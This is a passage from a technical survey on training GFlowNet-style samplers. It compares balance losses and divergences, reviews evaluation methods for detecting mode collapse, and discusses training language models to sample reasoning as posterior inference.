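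Better training trajectories partly remove the need for a low α. If the two explanations in the example appeared equally often in training, the pull on the missing one would be about 3 with the squared loss ½δ² and about 250 at α = 0. The squared loss is already strong enough in that case, and the larger correction could easily destabilize training. A low α is also risky with random trajectories in a large space, because large errors on graphs with negligible target probability then produce very large corrections.

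### Finding modes on grids and in bit strings

Hu and colleagues first compared their four losses on grids in four and five dimensions, with 20 cells per side and a mode near every corner. The samplers trained on their own draws. In four dimensions, the squared loss converged most slowly, but all four losses ended with almost the same error. In five dimensions, the squared loss failed completely, while the other three still worked in most cases. The choice of loss made a large difference to the final fit only in five dimensions, where the sampler could not find everything. That grid has 3.2 million cells and 32 modes, and each run drew only 800,000 trajectories.

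Fawkes and Hartford found the same pattern on a 128 × 128 grid with four modes. Samplers trained at α = 0 and α = 0.5 found all four modes faster than samplers trained with the squared loss. At α = 2, the sampler got stuck in the first mode it found. The losses ranked similarly whether training was on-policy or off-policy.

The bit-string test gives more information, because it measures both how many modes a sampler finds and how well its probabilities follow the scores. In the earlier task with 120-bit strings and 60 modes, trajectory balance with the squared loss had found every mode in only one run of five. The table shows the three alternatives:

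| | Linex(1) | Linex(1/2) | Shifted-Cosh |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs that found all 60 modes** | | | |
| Trajectory balance | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Detailed balance | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| **Median steps needed** | | | |
| Trajectory balance | 98,000 | 111,200 | 92,200 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 20,300 | 55,900 | 90,000 |
| Detailed balance | 10,800 | 11,700 | – |
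| **Rank correlation between probability and score** | | | |
| Trajectory balance | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Detailed balance | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The two Linex losses found every mode in all 30 runs, but their rank correlations were clearly lower than the 0.81 of trajectory balance with the squared loss. Shifted-Cosh with detailed balance had the highest correlation in the table but never found all the modes. Both measures are needed to compare these samplers, since judging by modes alone would favor Linex(1) despite its lower correlation.

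Hu and colleagues explain the difference by the size of the space. Training can't visit more than a tiny fraction of the 2¹²⁰ strings, so every sampler stays some way from the target. Zero-forcing losses then fit the part that the sampler covers more closely, while the others spread probability more widely and less accurately. (As before, the correlations leave out collapsed runs, which favors the squared loss.)

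Further tests in the same paper cover a wider range of α. With detailed balance, the median number of steps to find all the modes was 8,100 at α = −1, 10,800 at α = 0 and 13,400 at α = 1. At α = 2, none of the 15 runs across the three kinds of balance found every mode. The squared loss often found new modes fastest at the start and then slowed down, so a short training run could give the wrong impression of which loss covers more modes.

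For estimating posterior averages, covering too much is usually easier to correct than covering too little. *Rethinking Losses for Diffusion Bridge Samplers* points out that importance weighting can't correct the bias of a sampler that ignores modes. If the sampler covers everything, weighted estimates become exact with enough draws, though with some loss of efficiency. In the two-part example, 1,000 weighted draws from the even spread are equivalent to about 520 draws from the target, by the usual formula for effective sample size, while 1,000 from the collapsed sampler are equivalent to about two. Weighting requires a score for every draw, and it works only if the sampler covers the target reasonably well, which is unlikely for an untrained network in a space of 10¹⁸ graphs.

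### Molecules and handwritten digits

Hu and colleagues compared the losses on a molecule task with a sharpness exponent of 4. Across all 200,000 molecules from a training run, the squared loss and Shifted-Cosh gave higher average scores, and the two Linex losses gave more varied molecules, as expected. This pattern did not hold among only the best molecules, where Linex(1/2) was the most robust choice.

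Fawkes and Hartford tested values of α closer to 1 on SynFlowNet, a sampler that builds molecules only through feasible chemical reactions. Values further from 1 made training unstable, which fits the noise calculation above. They trained five samplers per setting on three drug targets. An α of 0.75 gave more diverse molecules than trajectory balance, while 1.2 caused clear mode collapse onto a few high-scoring molecules.

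Another experiment annealed α from 0.75 to 1.2, so that the sampler explored broadly at first and concentrated later. In five of six comparisons, this produced a larger share of high-scoring molecules than trajectory balance did, and it often improved diversity too. These comparisons measure how useful the molecules are, not whether each one appears in the right proportion. Unlike annealing β, annealing α does not change the target, but a run that ends at 1.2 still spends its last steps on a strongly mode-seeking loss. For sampling a posterior, it would be more sensible to anneal α towards 1 or keep it below 1.

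The digit experiment looks more directly at proportions. Fawkes and Hartford started with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps, and used one that already drew handwritten digits. They then trained it to draw only even or only odd digits, with a classifier's confidence as the reward. A correct sampler would draw the five permitted digits about equally often. Trajectory balance mostly drew digits of the right kind but produced too many 0s and 6s among the even ones. Losses with a lower α drew the digits more evenly, and annealing α gave the best balance between accuracy and evenness. (The same paper reports a similar trade-off for language models.)

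As with the clinic's graphs, checking the images one at a time wouldn't reveal the collapse, because every 0 is a valid even digit. Counting how often each digit appears would reveal it, but only because we know in advance that there are five modes.

### Do balance losses beat plain divergences?

Whitammer and colleagues reported that trajectory balance fitted difficult targets better than direct minimization of either KL divergence. Da Silva and colleagues, who repeated the comparison with better estimates of the KL gradients, suggest that this advantage came from bias or noise in the earlier estimates, not from the divergences themselves.

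Their main tool is the control variate, a random quantity with a known average that varies together with the noise. Subtracting a multiple of it reduces the noise without changing the average. The baselines in reverse-KL training are an example, since they subtract a multiple of ∇log P_F, which averages to zero. For a general divergence, the gradient has two parts:

E_{τ∼P_F}[ ∇h(τ) + h(τ) ∇log P_F(τ) ]

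where h(τ) is the quantity that the divergence averages over the sampler's draws. For the second part, da Silva and colleagues use the leave-one-out baseline. For the first, they subtract a multiple of ∇log P_F and estimate the best multiple from the batch. For reverse KL, that multiple is about one, so the first part vanishes and takes its noise with it. These corrections greatly reduced the variance of the gradients.

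The table gives their results, averaged over three runs. The first three rows measure the total absolute difference from the target, and the last row measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so lower is better in every row.

| | Trajectory balance | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary trees | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Sequences | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sets | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
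| Mixture of nine Gaussians | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The plain divergences matched or outperformed trajectory balance on every task. Two other divergences in the paper, from the α family with α = 0.5, scored 0.19 and 0.21 on the Gaussian mixture. Early in training on that mixture, the sampler trained with α = −2 covered the nine clusters but blurred them together, while the one trained with α = 2 concentrated on a single region. The sampler trained with α = 0.5 came closest to the target.

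Trajectory balance and reverse KL have the same expected gradient here, because the backward policy is fixed and all the trajectories come from the sampler. The gaps between them on sequences and sets must therefore come from how that gradient is estimated. Da Silva and colleagues used a learned Z_θ for trajectory balance, and they note that the KL divergence does not need one. The batch version of trajectory balance would have produced the same updates as their reverse KL, up to a constant factor. Those two rows are thus evidence against learning Z_θ on these tasks, not against balance losses in general.

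The choice of divergence makes a real difference on the Gaussian mixture. Trajectory balance and reverse KL have the same error, and forward KL has less than a third of it. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because there were only three runs and the standard deviation for forward KL was about 0.1. The balance framework can also follow forward KL if it uses Linex(1) instead of the squared loss.

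The weak KL results in the earlier on-policy tests seem more likely to come from noise than from bias. Da Silva and colleagues point out that Whitammer and colleagues used the average of the whole batch as a baseline, including the trajectory being corrected. This biases the estimate, but on-policy it only multiplies the average gradient by 1 − 1/N for a batch of N trajectories. With 64 trajectories, the gradient shrinks by less than 2%, which would make little difference with most optimizers.

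Da Silva and colleagues trained only on the sampler's own draws, so their results don't contradict the strongest evidence for trajectory balance, which comes from the off-policy causal-graph tests. In off-policy training, reverse KL needs importance weights, and Deleu notes that its gradient estimates then usually remain noisy even with a control variate.

*Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) raises a similar objection about unfair comparison for relative trajectory balance, a version of trajectory balance that fine-tunes pretrained models. An earlier comparison tested relative trajectory balance against only the plainest form of REINFORCE. The 2025 paper gives REINFORCE normalized importance weights, a baseline and the same exploratory trajectories. It also equates the relative trajectory balance loss with Trust-PCL, an existing reinforcement learning method.

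*Rethinking Losses for Diffusion Bridge Samplers* shows how much the gradient estimator alone can affect mode coverage. The paper measures coverage on a mixture of 40 Gaussians in 50 dimensions, where a score of 1 means the sampler covers all the modes evenly. One type of sampler scored 0.49 when it computed the reverse-KL gradient by differentiating through every sampling step. It scored 0.997 with the score-function estimator and a control variate, and 0.996 with the batch version of trajectory balance. Because the 0.997 score also came from minimizing reverse KL, the mode-seeking nature of that divergence does not explain the low score.

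The same paper favors reverse KL when the backward process is also learned. With fixed noise levels, reverse KL with the better estimator beat the balance loss on all five Bayesian problems with one type of sampler and on four with another. When the noise levels were learned too, training with the balance loss diverged on three of the five problems with the first type and four with the second. Reverse KL needed much less tuning, although it could still collapse with a badly chosen learning rate.

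There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble in this setting. Lowering reverse KL over trajectories lowers an upper bound on reverse KL over finished explanations, but the batch version of trajectory balance has no such guarantee. Fawkes and Hartford show that its on-policy updates to a learned backward policy do not follow any f-divergence. By a theorem of Hu and colleagues, those updates correspond to the function ½(log u)², which would define an f-divergence only if it were convex everywhere. Convexity fails wherever the sampler takes a trajectory less than about 37% as often as it should, so it fails where the sampler is missing part of the target.

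When the backward policy is fixed and trajectories are drawn on-policy, choosing between a balance loss and the corresponding divergence therefore mostly means choosing a gradient estimator. On current evidence, reverse KL is better when the backward policy is learned. Trajectory balance is better suited to off-policy trajectories. *Rethinking Losses for Diffusion Bridge Samplers* does not settle which works better when a learned backward process is combined with a replay buffer.

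## Checking whether a trained sampler matches its target

The loss is computed only on the trajectories in the training batches, so a sampler can finish training with a very low loss and still miss half of its target. Tests that use explanations from outside the sampler are more reliable, but the best of them either work only on small problems or require samples from the target.

### Why a low loss proves little

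In the earlier example, two explanations should each have probability 0.5, but the sampler gives the second only 0.001. If training stops there with log Z_θ settled, the average squared error on the sampler's own draws is about 0.048, which looks like nearly perfect training. If both explanations appeared equally often in the batches, the same sampler would have an average squared error of about 11.9.

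The first figure is low because Z_θ has settled at about half the true Z, which makes the error on the first explanation 0.007. The error on the second is −6.9, but that explanation makes up one draw in a thousand. An evaluation on 1,000 fresh draws would miss it 37% of the time, and in those cases the loss would be about 0.00005.

The on-policy loss can fall while the sampler gets worse, because a deeper collapse can lower it. As the second explanation's probability falls from 0.5, the loss rises to a peak of about 0.44 when the probability is near 0.08, then falls. At a probability of one in a billion, the loss is 0.0000004.

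A high loss doesn't prove that a sampler is far from its target either. *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) considers a sampler that draws every leaf of a large tree at the correct rate except one, which it almost never draws. With three branches at each of ten levels, the tree has 59,049 equally good leaves, so the missing leaf holds about 0.002% of the target. But if the sampler draws that leaf a million times less often than it should, the squared error in the leaf's log probability is 191.

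To prevent such spikes, Lei and colleagues add the same extra flow to both sides of the balance condition, which pulls the ratio of the two sides towards one. This steadies training, but it also lowers the reported loss without improving the sampler. A fair comparison of two samplers by loss therefore requires recomputing both losses without the extra flow.

### Bounds on the sampler's error

A loss becomes informative once we know how well the training trajectories cover the sampler's mistakes. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues made this precise in the bound that appeared earlier in connection with step errors:

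forward KL + reverse KL ≤ C · √( 2 · K · L )

For trajectory balance, the factors on the right are:

- **L**, half the average squared error on the training trajectories.
- **C**, the sum over all trajectories of the absolute difference between the sampler's probability and the target's.
- **K**, the coverage ratio. Dividing each of those absolute differences by C gives a distribution over the trajectories where sampler and target disagree. K is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under that distribution and its probability in training.

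The proof adds the two divergences over trajectories, which gives the sum of (P_F − p) · (δ + c). The offset c cancels because P_F and p both sum to one, so the bound holds even if Z_θ is wrong. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the average size of the errors by their root mean square, and K converts an average over the disagreements into an average over the training trajectories.

The example with the missing explanation shows how the factors work together:

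| | Sampler's own draws | Both explanations equally often |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| K | 500 | 1 |
| L | 0.024 | 5.96 |
| **Bound** | 4.9 | 3.45 |
| **True value** | 3.45 | 3.45 |

The bound is exact on even draws and fairly close on the sampler's own draws. But nobody can compute K without knowing the target. Setting K to 1, on the assumption that the sampler's own draws cover everything, would give a "bound" of 0.22, about a sixteenth of the true value. Also, L is the exact average loss, and an estimate from a few batches can be far too low.

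Other bounds have the same weakness. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error by a squared log ratio multiplied by a different measure of mismatch between distributions. *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves that the quantity trajectory balance minimizes is an upper bound on a KL divergence. That bound can't hold without conditions on Z_θ or on the source of the trajectories, because as the second explanation in the example becomes ever rarer, the on-policy loss goes to zero while the reverse KL approaches log 2, or about 0.69.

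Lei and colleagues avoid the coverage ratio by using the largest error instead of the average. They measure the result by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. If no trajectory has an error larger than b in either direction, then

total variation ≤ 1 − e^(−2b)

One b allows for errors in the sampler's probabilities and the other for the error in Z_θ. To guarantee a distance below 0.1, every trajectory must be within about 5% of balance. With detailed balance, the exponent also includes the number of steps, so for a 20-edge graph each step must be within 0.25%.

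Since nobody can check every trajectory, Lei and colleagues also give a version based on samples. It takes m trajectories from the target and n from the sampler. If all of them have errors of at most b, then with confidence 1 − 2α,

total variation ≤ e^(2b) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n

With 1,000 trajectories from each source and no error above 0.05, the distance is at most 0.11 with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't include the size of the space, but a single sampled trajectory that is off by more than about 41% makes the guarantee uninformative.

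Samples from the target are hard to get. When they are unavailable, Lei and colleagues use a stored set of the best explanations found so far, and the guarantee then covers only the proportions within that set. They note that the guarantee nearly extends to the whole target if the set holds most of the total score and Z_θ matches the set's total. A collapsed sampler easily meets the second condition, because its Z_θ settles at the total score of the explanations it draws. Whether the set holds most of the total score remains in doubt, and the set itself can't confirm it.

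### Errors that training leaves behind

Training often stops because the gradient has become very small. Hu and colleagues prove that at such a point

forward KL + reverse KL ≤ C · ( √K · residual + constant · size of the gradient )

The residual is the root mean square, over the training trajectories, of the part of the log errors that no small change to the network's weights would reduce. It has no effect on the gradient, so it doesn't affect training. The constant is large when some useful change to the weights barely alters the errors on the training trajectories.

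If every building step has its own adjustable logit, the residual is always zero. A zero gradient then implies that the sampler is correct, as long as K is finite and the proof's other conditions hold. Real networks share weights between steps, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions still need checking for such networks.

A sampler can have a small residual and still match its target poorly, as the sampler that has to choose two yes/no parts independently shows. When it has collapsed on "both yes", its on-policy gradient is zero, so more training of the same kind would change nothing. Its average squared error is only 0.033, all of it residual, but the two divergences add up to 3.6 because the sampler almost never produces "both no".

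Common network designs can have this problem too. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studies graph neural networks, which compute a description of each node from those of its neighbors. In some symmetric graphs, such a network can't distinguish between two different edges, so it must add them with equal probability. In one test, the two resulting graphs had scores of 0.1 and 0.9, but the standard sampler drew each half the time throughout training. A version that also takes as input the graphs produced by each possible step learned the right proportions. This problem should affect causal graphs less, provided that the network can tell the columns apart by name.

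The damage from a remaining error depends on where it occurs. da Silva and colleagues start from a perfectly balanced sampler and send some extra flow e through one step, on to whatever can follow it. The total variation distance then lies between

e/(Z + e) · (1 − S) and e/(Z + e) · (1 − s)

where S is the combined target probability of all explanations reachable after that step, and s is the smallest single probability among them.

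Suppose the clinic's sampler, with Z = 20, sends 5 extra units of flow from the empty graph to the graph with only stress → sleep. The explanations reachable from that graph have about 68% of the target probability. The sampler's distance from the target is about 0.06 if the extra flow spreads over these explanations in proportion to their scores, and 0.20 if it all ends up in a graph with a very low score. Errors near the start of a construction can therefore do more harm than errors near the end, and averaging over steps hides this difference. This result covers only one kind of error, so it can't be used to convert a measured loss into a distance.

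### Exact enumeration

The strongest test is to compute every probability on a problem small enough to allow it. For the sampler, one starts with probability 1 at the empty graph and passes it forward through each possible edge addition. This visits each partial graph only once, so there is no need to list every order in which a graph could be built. With three columns, Deleu counts 25 graphs and 48 edge additions.

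The table shows the results of several tests on the two clinic samplers introduced at the start. Sampler A always draws the first good graph, and sampler B draws all 25 graphs equally often. We assume that A adds its two edges in either order equally often, and that B's edge orders also follow the backward policy.

| | Perfect sampler | Sampler A (collapsed) | Sampler B (spread out) |
|---|---|---|---|
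| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Lower estimate of Z | 20 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Upper estimate of Z | 20 | infinite | 108 |
| Effective sample size, as a share of draws | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| Good graphs found in 1,000 draws | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average score of the draws | 5.4 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

Total variation shows that both samplers are bad but not that they fail in opposite ways. When all the probabilities are available, the two KL divergences show the difference. For A, the reverse KL is 1.2 and the forward KL is infinite. For B, they are 2.7 and 1.7.

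Comparing the target with observed frequencies is a poor substitute for computing the sampler's probabilities. Lei and colleagues drew 100,000 samples on a four-dimensional grid with about a million cells and measured error as the sum of absolute differences between observed frequencies and target probabilities, which can be at most 2. Their best method had an error of 0.66, but by their score formula even a perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.62, because the typical good cell receives only one or two draws. Trajectory balance had an error of 1.875 in every run, which equals 2 × 15/16, the value expected from a sampler stuck in one of the grid's 16 corner regions.

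Enumeration only works on small problems, and success there is weak evidence that a sampler will explore a large one well. For causal graphs, one can also test a sampler on some posteriors too large to enumerate, by comparing its samples with exact draws. Deleu describes methods that produce these draws without listing all the graphs, if the marginal likelihood splits into separate terms for each column and its direct causes. The fastest takes time proportional to about 2.83^d for d columns, which is around a billion for 20 columns, compared with 10⁷² possible graphs.

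### Lower and upper estimates of Z

Draws from the target make it possible to bracket log Z from both sides. Both estimates average the same quantity, over different trajectories:

lower = E_{τ∼P_F}[ log( R(x) P_B(τ | x) / P_F(τ) ) ] = log Z − reverse KL

upper = E_{τ∼p}[ log( R(x) P_B(τ | x) / P_F(τ) ) ] = log Z + forward KL

Papers call them the evidence lower bound (ELBO) and evidence upper bound (EUBO). Their difference is the sum of the two divergences over trajectories, and *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025) recommends it as an indicator of sampling quality. In the example with the missing explanation, the lower estimate corresponds to half the true Z and the upper one to about 16 times it.

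The lower estimate needs only the sampler's own draws, and on-policy training already provides it because log Z_θ settles at that value. But it barely changes when the sampler collapses. Missing half of the target lowers it by only log 2, or 0.69, which is easy to overlook when log Z is −5,000 and unknown. *Beyond ELBOs* (2024), a comparison of sampling methods, therefore recommends the upper estimate for measuring mode collapse. *No Trick, No Treat* (2025) uses the lower estimate to judge the fit within each mode and the upper one to judge coverage.

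The effective sample size measures how evenly the importance weights are spread over the sampler's own draws. Sampler A scores 100% because all its draws have the same weight. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025), a paper on training samplers for molecular structures, reports this measure but notes that it may not fully capture mode collapse. The measure is more useful alongside the upper estimate of Z. A high effective sample size with a large gap between the two estimates of Z indicates collapse. A low effective sample size suggests that the sampler spreads too widely.

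Where exact sampling is impossible, the draws for the upper estimate usually come from a long Markov chain. *Discrete diffusion samplers and bridges* (2026) ran a specialized chain for about 17 million steps and kept one state in every 1,024. If the chain misses the same mode as the sampler, the upper estimate will wrongly suggest that the sampler matches its target. The estimate can also wrongly suggest a mismatch, because it penalizes a sampler for adding edges in the wrong order even if the sampler draws every graph with the correct probability.

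Another check needs no draws from the target. The scores of any distinct explanations add up to a lower bound on Z. If sampler A's Z_θ is 6 and someone finds a second graph that scores 6, the true Z must be at least 12. Passing this check proves little, but if the sum exceeds Z_θ, then Z_θ is too low. After on-policy training, the most likely reason is collapse.

### Held-out explanations

A few good explanations from outside the sampler can reveal modes it has missed, even if they aren't a fair sample of the target. They might come from experts, a Markov chain or a second sampler trained from different starting weights. A second sampler is especially useful because chance partly determines which mode remains after a collapse, so two runs may well keep different ones.

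The test compares each explanation's score with the sampler's probability of drawing it. To estimate that probability for an explanation x, one takes x apart in several random orders and averages P_F(τ)/P_B(τ | x). *Avoid What You Know* (2026) multiplies this average by Z_θ to get the sampler's implied score for x. In the missing-explanation example, with both true scores set at 0.5, the implied scores are 0.50 and 0.0005. The estimate is unreliable if the sampler mostly builds a large graph in a few of its many possible orders. A modest number of random orders would probably miss those few, and the sampler would seem to have dropped a graph it draws regularly.

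Many papers summarize this comparison with only the correlation between log-probability and log score, which can miss serious errors. A sampler trained perfectly on scores raised to the 16th power has a correlation of exactly 1, because its log-probabilities are still linear in the log scores. The error appears only in the slope, which is 16 instead of 1. A correlation can also hide a large error on a single explanation. Suppose the log scores of 100 held-out explanations have a standard deviation of 3, and the sampler is exactly right on 99 of them but draws the last one 1,000 times too rarely. The correlation is still about 0.97, even if that explanation holds half of the posterior. Plotting the points is better. A dropped mode appears far below the line, and a sampler that spreads too widely has a slope well below 1.

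da Silva and colleagues propose a related test called flow consistency in subgraphs. It takes a small random set of finished explanations, rescales both the sampler's probabilities and the scores to add up to one within the set, and computes the total variation distance. The result is the average over many such sets. Z cancels, so no estimate of it is necessary. On two small tasks, the test ranked samplers almost as the true distance did (rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90) and took up to a thousandth of the computing time.

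The measured distance depends heavily on which sets are chosen. On a set containing the graph that sampler A concentrates on and another of the clinic's good graphs, A has a distance of 0.5 and sampler B has zero. On a set with one good graph and one very poor one, B's distance is about 0.5. Da Silva and colleagues take their sets from batches of trajectories drawn from a fixed policy. If that policy were sampler A itself, every set would contain only the graph A concentrates on, and the test would detect no mismatch.

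### Planted modes and simulated data

One can also build a problem whose modes are known in advance, such as the grids and bit strings in earlier experiments, and measure the share of draws that lands on each mode. These shares matter more than whether each mode turns up at all. They distinguish the two failures well, because a collapsed sampler draws far too rarely from some modes, while one that spreads too widely draws too often from the space between them. If the known modes are put in the replay buffer before the sampler finds them, the test measures memory instead of exploration.

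With causal graphs, some modes are known without having to be planted. Under a suitable score and a uniform prior, Markov-equivalent graphs have exactly the same score, so the sampler should draw them equally often. To test this, one can take any graph the sampler draws, reverse arrows to get its equivalents, and compare their probabilities. Sampler A fails this test immediately. The test works on real data with any number of columns, but it can't detect the loss of a whole group of equivalent graphs, and sampler B passes it.

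A calibration test draws a graph from the prior, simulates a table of data from it, and uses the sampler to estimate the probability of a statement such as "relieving stress eases pain". After many repetitions, statements that received a probability of 70% should be true about 70% of the time. A sampler that collapses like A would assign 100% probability to one graph on every table like the clinic's, and that graph would be correct about 30% of the time.

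Calibration alone isn't enough, because a sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior is perfectly calibrated. The test also needs a measure of how much the sampler learned from the data, such as the average log-probability it assigned to the true graph. If each statement is about a single arrow, the test can also miss errors in combinations of arrows, such as the loops in AVICI's graphs. The test needs little compute only for a network that takes the data as an input, and its results may not hold for real tables that differ from the simulated ones.

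### Counts of modes and average scores

The most common measures, how many high-scoring objects a sampler finds and how high its best ones score, are also the weakest. da Silva and colleagues tested them on samplers that use intermediate scores but whose final flow doesn't have to equal the true score. Such a sampler can reach zero loss on every step and still sample in proportion to the score times an arbitrary learned factor. During training, these samplers found many more high-scoring objects than one trained with trajectory balance, and their best objects scored higher. Only flow consistency showed that the trajectory balance sampler had learned the target and the others hadn't.

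A measure that the literature calls accuracy did no better. It divides the average score of the draws by the average score under the target, capped at 100%. The incorrect samplers got 100% on every task, while trajectory balance got between 81% and 97%. Sampler A would also get 100%, because it draws only top-scoring graphs, and Sampler B would get 15%. The average score can therefore reveal excessive spreading, but collapse tends to raise it.

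Mode counts often include everything that turned up during training, which describes the search more than the finished sampler. Lei and colleagues counted both on a task with 8,967 modes, where samplers build RNA strings of 14 bases. The figures are averages over five runs:

| | Modes found during training | Modes in 100,000 draws from the final sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive teacher | 5,397 | 605 |
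| Method of Lei and colleagues | 3,483 | 704 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 3,357 | 620 |
| Trajectory balance | 3,206 | 592 |
| Detailed balance | 1,990 | 499 |

The adaptive teacher found by far the most modes during training, but the final samplers from two of the other methods drew more modes than its final sampler did. Even the second column is hard to interpret without knowing how many modes a perfect sampler would produce in 100,000 draws.

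A count also depends heavily on the number of draws. In the missing-explanation example, 64 draws usually miss the second explanation. 10,000 draws almost always include it, which gives a perfect count of two out of two even though the sampler draws that explanation 500 times less often than it should.

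## Training a language model to sample explanations

If we treat a language model's written reasoning as the explanation of an answer, the model is an explanation sampler, and the losses from earlier sections apply almost unchanged. However, most models that reason in writing learned to do so through ordinary reinforcement learning, which tends to leave them with only a few ways of reaching an answer.

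### A chain of reasoning as a hidden explanation

Suppose a patient's record shows that their pain eased during a holiday. Call the question about the holiday Q, the recorded outcome A, and a written explanation x. The explanation is hidden, because the record contains Q and A but not x. A frozen copy of the language model can supply the score:

R(x) = p(x | Q) · p(A | Q, x)

The first factor is the prior, the probability of writing this explanation before seeing the outcome. The second is the likelihood, the probability of the outcome given the explanation. Adding up the scores of all possible explanations gives Z = p(A | Q), so the target R(x)/Z is the posterior p(x | Q, A). In this invented example, all other explanations have negligible scores:

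| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Score | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress at work was causing the pain | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 50% |
| The office chair was causing it | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 25% |
| The timing was a coincidence | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 25% |

Text is easier to handle than causal graphs in one way, because a language model writes from the first word to the last. Each text can therefore be built in only one order, and the backward policy always has probability one. One pass through the network gives the exact probability of a text, which leaves only Z unknown. But an explanation can have thousands of wordings, so a large number of distinct texts may contain very few distinct explanations. The probability of sampling an explanation should be the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings.

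When a program can check answers, the model usually sees only the question, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If we treat that reward as the likelihood, the posterior is the prior restricted to chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer. Dymetman derived the same distribution as the limit of reinforcement learning when the KL penalty goes to zero. So the ideal target of ordinary training on checkable questions is a posterior, and we need to explain why training fails to reach it.

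### From subtrajectory balance to delayed data

Hu, Jain and colleagues introduced this kind of training in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2024), using subtrajectory balance. According to *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, which builds on their method, the log score was a weighted sum of a frozen model's log-probability and a task score. Since the model can stop after any word, they used the stopping probability in place of a learned flow. Their replay buffer favored high-scoring texts.

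In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2025), some machines generate answers continuously while others update the network. This saves time because generating long answers takes up much of the training. The answers then come from an older copy of the model, but trajectory balance still works because its solution does not depend on where the trajectories come from.

The developers of the Kimi models, a family of large language models, used a closely related squared error. Fawkes and Hartford give the loss for Kimi K1.5 and K2 as the average over a batch of

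[ λ log( q(x) / q_old(x) ) + r̄ − r(x) ]²

where λ is the KL weight, q_old is the copy of the model that wrote the answers, and r̄ is the batch's average reward. This is the batch version of trajectory balance multiplied by λ², with the average reward standing in for λ log Z. That substitution is exact for the batch estimate while q and q_old are the same, and approximately right if they differ little or λ is small.

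This loss uses the older copy as its prior instead of a fixed starting model, so the target drifts. If training reached its target in every round before replacing the older copy, then after k rounds the model would sample in proportion to the original prior times exp(k · r/λ). Ten rounds would have the same effect as dividing the KL weight λ by ten. This hardly affects the proportions among correct answers when rewards are 0 or 1, but with graded rewards it sharpens the target even if no one chose a larger β.

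### Three causes of narrowing

In 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argued that plain reward maximization is a flawed objective for language models because it collapses their distribution. More recent papers disagree about why models still collapse with a KL penalty. There are three candidate causes, each needing a different remedy.

**The target puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward outcomes.** At common KL weights, small differences in reward make the target so sharp that even a perfect sampler would look collapsed, as GX-Chen and colleagues pointed out. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument about training without a KL penalty. In an idealized version of this training, each outcome's log-probability rises at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. The log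 ratio of two outcomes' probabilities therefore grows at a rate equal to their difference in reward. If two outcomes start equally probable, one with reward 1.0 becomes about 150 times as probable as one with reward 0.9 after 50 units of time. This would happen even if every batch contained every outcome.

Following the gradient of the average reward favors correct answers that are already probable. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.4, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The ideal target keeps the 4 to 1 ratio between the correct answers. But under the exact gradient, an answer's logit changes in proportion to its current probability, so the first correct answer's logit initially grows four times as fast as the second's. If each answer has its own logit and there is no KL penalty, the ratio reaches about 30 to 1 by the time only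 1% of answers are wrong. A KL penalty with weight 0.001 would eventually restore the ratio, but its gradient is typically hundreds of times smaller than the reward's initial gradient.

**The model rarely samples some correct explanations.** If a correct line of reasoning has a probability of 1 in 10,000, only about one in 600 groups of 16 attempts will include it. *SAGE* (2026) describes how training with a reverse-KL penalty neglects such reasoning. The update multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so reasoning that was rare tends to stay rare even when it is rewarded.

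The standard method in this field, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), is vulnerable to all three problems. It samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It doesn't reinforce answers that weren't sampled, and if every answer in the group is correct, there is no reward signal, however similar the answers are.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability with which the model produces that outcome. If training treats the divided reward as a constant, the expected gradient is

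E_{x∼q}[ (r(x)/q(x)) ∇log q(x) ] = Σ r(x) ∇log q(x)

which, apart from a constant factor, is the downhill direction of forward KL to a target proportional to the reward. This addresses the first two causes but not the third, because a rare outcome still gets no correction until it appears.

### Whether the direction of the KL is to blame

People often hope to prevent collapse by replacing the usual reverse-KL penalty with a forward one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes more than the way training approaches its target. It changes the target itself. Maximizing the average reward minus λ · KL(prior ‖ q) leads to

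q(x) = λ · prior(x) / ( Λ − r(x) )

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. They also prove that training with this penalty does not in general follow the gradient of forward KL to any fixed target. A forward-KL penalty therefore doesn't inherit the mass-covering behavior of forward-KL training.

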